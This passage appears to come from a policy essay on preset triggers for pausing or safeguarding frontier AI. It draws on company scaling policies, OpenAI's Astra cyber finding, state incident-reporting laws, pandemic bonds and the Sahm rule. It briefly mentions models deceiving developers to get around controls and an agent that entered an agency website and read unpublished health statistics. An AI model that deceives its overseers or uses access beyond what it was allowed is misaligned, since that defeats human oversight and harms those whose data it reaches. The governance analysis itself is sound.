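If the agreement gives inspectors ten months to detect cheating and the leader can respond immediately, the deadline is short enough for breaches at the start of the pause but too long for those after about month 7. A follower that starts cheating at month 12 of a two-year pause catches up in 8.61 months, so inspectors could meet their deadline and still report the breach six weeks too late. Gan suggests a detection standard that tightens during the pause, an earlier scheduled restart or additional safeguards.

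A slow response also shortens the agreement. Gan gives an example in which each country compares the cost of monitoring with its gain from cooperating. The countries can sustain the agreement until month 18.9 if the response is immediate, month 14.8 if it takes one month, and month 10.9 if it takes two. Each month of delay therefore shortens cooperation by about four months.

The leader must also be willing to carry out its threat to restart development. When Gan uses the takeoff model's own high risk of catastrophe, during the first 6.1 months the leader would rather keep waiting than restart a race, even after it catches the follower cheating. A trigger does little to deter cheating if everyone expects the leader to ignore it.

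These dates depend heavily on the inputs. The six-month gap and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's scenario. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader and relied only on its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. Being overtaken might also matter less than the inequality implies. In Gan's calibration, a leader that waits out a 36-month pause while the follower cheats still reaches the final milestone first, because it does research faster once it restarts. The follower gains only if its temporary lead is valuable in itself.

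### Writing triggers when people know least

People have to write triggers before the window opens, when they know least about how it will begin. Sarma and colleagues are wary of automatic "trip wires" for this reason. They note that no single AI milestone has yet caused a dramatic change in policy, partly because thresholds are hard to specify in advance and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully foresee. In its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), Anthropic reports a similar problem with its preset capability levels, which it found "far more ambiguous than we anticipated." It sometimes couldn't tell whether a model had passed one.

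*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a forum post, proposes that developers act as if they had written commitments years ago. Its example is an imagined promise from 2020 to pause development if AI appeared deceptive or misaligned, a condition models have since met or nearly met. But anyone inventing such a promise today knows which conditions have come true, and deception by a model too weak to do much harm may not justify a pause. The example supports critics of early triggers at least as well as defenders. It still shows how easily people can get used to behavior that would once have alarmed them, which is a reason to write thresholds down early.

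Karnofsky accepts that current commitments may look ill-conceived after another year or two of learning, but he argues that different dangers often need the same safeguards, such as protecting a model from theft, so preparing for the wrong danger can still be useful. This argument supports better security more strongly than it supports a pause, because a developer loses much more by pausing if the expected danger isn't there. Karnofsky also thinks if-then commitments suit a few distinct catastrophes better than harms that build up through many small incidents. A gradual acceleration of research is an awkward case because it could end in a catastrophe without any one step that clearly calls for a response.

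In the invented 12-month example, 4.25 of the 5.75 months saved come from faster agreement and mobilization. This suggests that a company can limit the problem by naming the person who decides, reserving computing power and drafting the orders in advance, since it can do all this without knowing exactly which test will reveal the start of the window. A panel can then set the threshold and update it every few months. But if the panel members argue over whether AI has reached the threshold, much of the saved time is lost again.

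Regular reviews can correct a bad threshold, but they also let a company raise the threshold just as its models approach it. The company could reduce the temptation to do so by letting stricter thresholds apply at once and weaker ones only after six months. A weaker threshold adopted at the start of a six-month window would then not take effect until the window ended.

A revisable trigger can still speed up preparation. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a 2026 post about Anthropic's revised policy, Karnofsky writes that one of his original aims was to make companies work urgently on safeguards. He explains that the prospect of embarrassment for falling short could create this urgency without ironclad promises. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* concludes that honesty about a company's constraints is better than commitments it won't keep. But a promise that a company can revise gives its rivals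 little reason to slow down, so it does more to speed up mobilization inside the company than to help competing companies agree.

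## How triggers set in advance have performed

Premise 5, that triggers can shorten the delay with acceptable downsides, has now had some real tests. Since 2025, AI companies have reached or approached several thresholds they had set in advance, and pandemic finance and recession policy provide older examples. The important questions in each case are whether the trigger fired in time, whether the promised response followed, and whether the trigger fired when it shouldn't have.

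### Safeguards before proof

Anthropic groups its safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and until May 2025 all its models ran under ASL-2. ASL-3 adds stronger measures meant to keep people from using a model to help make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and from stealing its weights, the numbers that make it work. Anthropic announced on May 22 that it was applying ASL-3 to Claude Opus 4 (Crouse, 2025, *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*).

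Anthropic had not determined whether Opus 4 needed this protection. It called the decision a precaution that its policy allowed, and said it might remove the safeguards if more tests showed that the model was below the threshold. But by Anthropic's summary, the policy required the stricter standard unless the company had determined that a model was sufficiently far below the threshold. It had not determined this for Opus 4, so the trigger arguably made the safeguards mandatory.

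The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started on them early. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began when its latest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, didn't yet need them. The safeguards included more than 100 security controls, some of which limit how fast data can leave the computers that store the weights, and filters that block help with weapons. If the safeguards had been late, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* would have required the company to reduce the risk to an acceptable level by other means until they were ready.

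Anthropic had also made the standard slightly easier to meet eight days earlier. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that on May 14, 2025, the company widened the group of insiders whom ASL-3 security didn't have to stop. It reasoned that the danger came mainly from many users getting around a model's restrictions, and much less from the few employees who might be able to steal the model. That is plausible, but the company was changing a requirement just as it was about to apply.

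Nobody knows whether this was a false alarm. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer use those tests to argue that the risk was low, but passing them didn't show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they end. If it was a mistake, it used some computing power and blocked some legitimate requests, and those losses were small enough that Anthropic didn't need to settle the question first.

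OpenAI has done much the same with its "High" risk level. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) commits the company to start on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross a threshold, even before a formal finding. In June 2025, OpenAI described its preparations for High biological risk, and a month later it treated ChatGPT agent as High without definite evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026, it first treated a model as High in cybersecurity, again as a precaution.

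In all these cases, the company could release its product once it finished the safeguards, so managers had a commercial reason to finish them. They wouldn't have that reason to carry out a promise to stop.

### Astra and the Critical level

For its next level, Critical, OpenAI did promise in April 2025 to "halt further development" of a model until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. A model is Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached Critical.

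GPT-6 Astra was the first model to put this to the test.

| Date in 2026 | OpenAI's finding | What the 2025 text called for | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 7 | Could not rule out Critical | Extra safeguards during development if it forecast that a model would reach Critical | Tightened security and paused Astra work that didn't meet the new rules |
| August 18 | No change | An updated framework before any model reached Critical | Said it would revise the framework |
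| September 1 | Astra is Critical | A halt until it had specified Critical-level safeguards | Judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| September 3 | No change | Safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk | Began a restricted release |

The first step was fast. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced the new controls, including monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent, the day after the company reached its conclusion. OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks, but *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to both the Hugging Face break-in and the evidence about Astra, so the trigger was not the only cause.

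It is harder to say whether OpenAI kept its promise to halt. Some training and testing of Astra continued under the stricter controls throughout August. But the promise applied to models that had reached Critical, and OpenAI announced that finding in *Path to Astra* (2026) together with its judgment that the safeguards were sufficient. Read literally, the promise never required OpenAI to halt. There may be an innocent reason for the timing, since the tests took weeks. But a company that decides both when a model has crossed the threshold and when the safeguards are sufficient can always avoid a halt by making the two decisions together.

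The update to the framework was late by any standard. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was still rewriting the framework on August 18, and that most of the text dated back to 2023. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum post on the 2025 version, had already complained that the sections on safeguards didn't specify how confident the company had to be that the safeguards worked. The author concluded that the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

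Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which was responsible for assessing catastrophic risks, in July. OpenAI denies this. If the report is right, the company disbanded the team a few weeks before its most important assessment so far.

OpenAI's new monitoring system has a much stricter trigger than the framework's. When the system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. They are supposed to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Pausing was not the default after the June alert. The system uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it monitors.

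By November OpenAI also required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before public release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) cites GPT-6.1 Astra as a model the company held back because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. A review like this is harder to overlook than a threshold because the model can't move to the next stage without it.

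### The promise to pause

GovAI explains that Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next safety level. Anthropic replaced that commitment on February 24, 2026.

Under the new policy, Anthropic would delay a highly capable model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it would delay only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that catastrophic risk is contained, it would delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Neither situation covers a close race in which a rival is careless, which is when a promise to pause would have the greatest downside.

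Anthropic's stated reasons were that its thresholds had proved ambiguous, the US government had moved toward promoting AI competitiveness, and the highest levels required safeguards that no company could build alone. It cited a RAND report that describes security against the most capable states as "currently not possible". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead."

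Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely think it broke its word. Anthropic had always said it would revise the policy, and it changed the text before reaching the higher levels, so it didn't ignore a trigger that had already fired. But a promise to pause is meant to hold even when pausing would hurt the company.

Anthropic has since revised the policy four more times, on April 2, April 29, May 26 and July 8. These revisions may not have weakened the policy, but at that pace the rules would go through about five versions in a six-month window. The company can still choose to slow down. It later delayed the first stage of training for new frontier models by six weeks, and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident.

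### Triggers for automated research

None of these cases involved AI's ability to do AI research, the threshold closest to the start of the window. OpenAI's framework has a Critical level for this ability too, with the same promise to halt. A model can reach it by being a superhuman research scientist, or by producing a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that the same progress took in 2024 and sustaining that pace for several months.

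The second test is designed to trigger late. If "several months" means three, OpenAI would make as much progress as 15 months at the 2024 pace would bring before the test was met, and half of a six-month window would be gone. The first test could be met sooner, but people would have to agree on what counts as a superhuman researcher.

Anthropic's 2026 threshold is a model that could compress two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. This threshold should be met much earlier than OpenAI's fivefold test, but it leads to security research, better records of internal work and outside review of the company's risk reports, without an unconditional pause. Anthropic has already had trouble establishing whether its speedup was above or below twofold.

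On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits that all companies would share. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before their models passed an agreed level of capability. One suggested measure of capability is perplexity, which tracks how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Since reasoning models drove much of the 2024 speed-up, a trigger based on perplexity alone could have missed it. Outsiders also can't check the scores OpenAI has published, because they come from its internal code.

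### Deadlines in state law

Two US state laws set deadlines for developers to report serious incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives frontier developers 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident" to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, allows 72 hours. Fifteen days is 8 percent of a six-month window, and 72 hours is less than 2 percent.

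These limits would help most with delays like the 28 days OpenAI took to tell Australia about the Medicare breach, but they might not have applied to that breach. California's definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm, and models that deceive their developer to get around its controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk. An agent reading unpublished health statistics probably doesn't qualify. Even if it did, the report would go to California, not to the agency whose website the agent had entered.

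The clock also starts only when the developer discovers the incident, so neither deadline limits the time a developer takes to notice one.

A gradual acceleration of research isn't an incident under SB 53. The closest rule requires large developers to send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. In the worst case, officials would learn about a change halfway through a six-month window. California keeps incident reports confidential and will publish only anonymized yearly summaries, so one agency can learn of an incident quickly without it becoming common knowledge.

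SB 53 gives companies' own triggers some legal force. A large developer must publish a safety framework and can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation for not following it. OpenAI (2026) published a governance framework in May to show how its practices fit this law and the European Union's code of practice. But a developer can avoid a fine by weakening its framework before breaking it, as long as it publishes the new text and its reasons within 30 days.

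### The pandemic bonds

The World Bank sold $320 million of pandemic bonds in 2017 to get money to poor countries early in an outbreak. Investors earned high interest and lost some or all of their money if an outbreak met conditions set in advance. The bank estimated that such a scheme could have released $100 million against Ebola in West Africa in July 2014. Money on that scale started to flow three months later, after cases had risen tenfold.

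The next big Ebola outbreak, in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, began in 2018 and killed more than 2,200 people, but the bonds paid nothing. Their conditions for Ebola required at least 20 deaths in a second country, and only a few people died across the border in Uganda. The earlier West African outbreak, which killed thousands of people in three countries, would have met this requirement. A separate fund in the same scheme had more flexible rules and provided about $60 million.

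Covid-19 was slow to meet the bonds' conditions for payment. The bonds could not pay until 12 weeks after an outbreak began, which was March 24, 2020, counting from China's report of the first cluster of cases on December 31. Other conditions, including one on how fast cases were growing in poorer countries, delayed the payment further. The firm that did the calculations confirmed on April 17 that the outbreak had met every condition, and the World Bank then released about $196 million for 64 countries.

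The conditions for releasing the money were met 108 days after China reported the outbreak and 78 days after the World Health Organization declared an international emergency. By then well over 100,000 people had died. The terms were strict partly because investors wanted objective conditions that would rarely be met. This protected them from false alarms but made the money useless for stopping an outbreak early.

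### The Sahm rule

In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically at the start of a recession. Payments would begin when the average unemployment rate over the latest three months was at least half a percentage point above the lowest such average in the previous year. Sahm chose the half-point rule with past recessions in view, so its good fit to them is less impressive than it sounds.

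The Sahm rule fired on August 2, 2024. Unemployment had been 4.0, 4.1 and 4.3 percent from May to July, an average of 4.13 percent. The lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.60 percent, so the rise was 0.53 percentage points. The National Bureau of Economic Research didn't declare a recession. Sahm doubted that one had begun, because unemployment had risen partly as more people, including recent immigrants, looked for work.

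Congress had never adopted the payments, so the false alarm cost very little. If it had, the government would have owed people 0.7 percent of GDP, or about $200 billion, while inflation was still above the central bank's target.

Even a mechanical rule can lag behind fast-moving events. In 2020 the Sahm rule would have fired on May 8, when the government published April's unemployment figures. That was a month before the bureau's committee announced the recession, but the two-month downturn was already over.

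A trigger for AI could misfire as the Sahm rule did in 2024 if capability scores rose faster only because companies had bought more chips.

### Better design and outside enforcement

| Trigger | Fired in time? | Promised response followed? | Fired wrongly? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic's ASL-3, 2025 | Yes | Yes, under a slightly easier standard | Unknown |
| OpenAI's High level | Yes, before proof | Yes | Unknown |
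| OpenAI's Critical level, Astra | Yes, counting from August 7 | Stronger safeguards, but no full halt | No, by OpenAI's later finding |
| Anthropic's promise to pause | Never fired | Anthropic withdrew it first | No |
| Pandemic bonds, Ebola | Never fired | No payment due | No |
| Pandemic bonds, Covid-19 | No, 108 days after the first report | Yes | No |
| Sahm rule, 2024 | No recession to catch | Congress had adopted no payments | Yes |

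Better design would have helped with several of these failures. The World Bank could have paid a small amount on early signs of an outbreak and the rest once it had spread, without requiring deaths in a second country. The Sahm rule could have required a second sign, such as falling employment, before full payment. A trigger for AI research could combine the speed of progress with a direct measure of how much of the work AI does. Added conditions can delay a real alarm, so it makes sense to attach them only to expensive responses.

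Disputed measurements are also partly a problem of trigger design. Anthropic and OpenAI both acted in time when they asked whether they could rule out a dangerous capability. Anthropic might still be waiting if it had required proof of the capability. In both cases the company had begun preparing beforehand, controlled everything it needed, and could keep selling its products afterward. A long pause would meet at most the first of these conditions, so these successes are much better evidence for triggers that add safeguards than for triggers that stop development.

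A well-designed trigger can't prevent a company from rewriting its promise when keeping it becomes burdensome. A rule that weaker thresholds take effect only after six months would slow this down, but the same company could repeal the rule. A better definition of Critical also helps little if the developer chooses when to announce the finding. Solving both problems requires someone outside the company who can set the assessment date and impose a penalty large enough to deter it. OpenAI says it paused its most capable models at a competitive disadvantage, without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards. Its proposal for shared limits doesn't specify who would enforce them.

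An enforcer can't fix a badly chosen trigger, however. The pandemic bonds had binding contracts and an independent firm to judge whether the conditions were met, but nobody could rewrite the terms when Ebola spread through the Congo. A legally binding AI trigger would therefore need a way to correct mistakes without the consent of the company it restrains.
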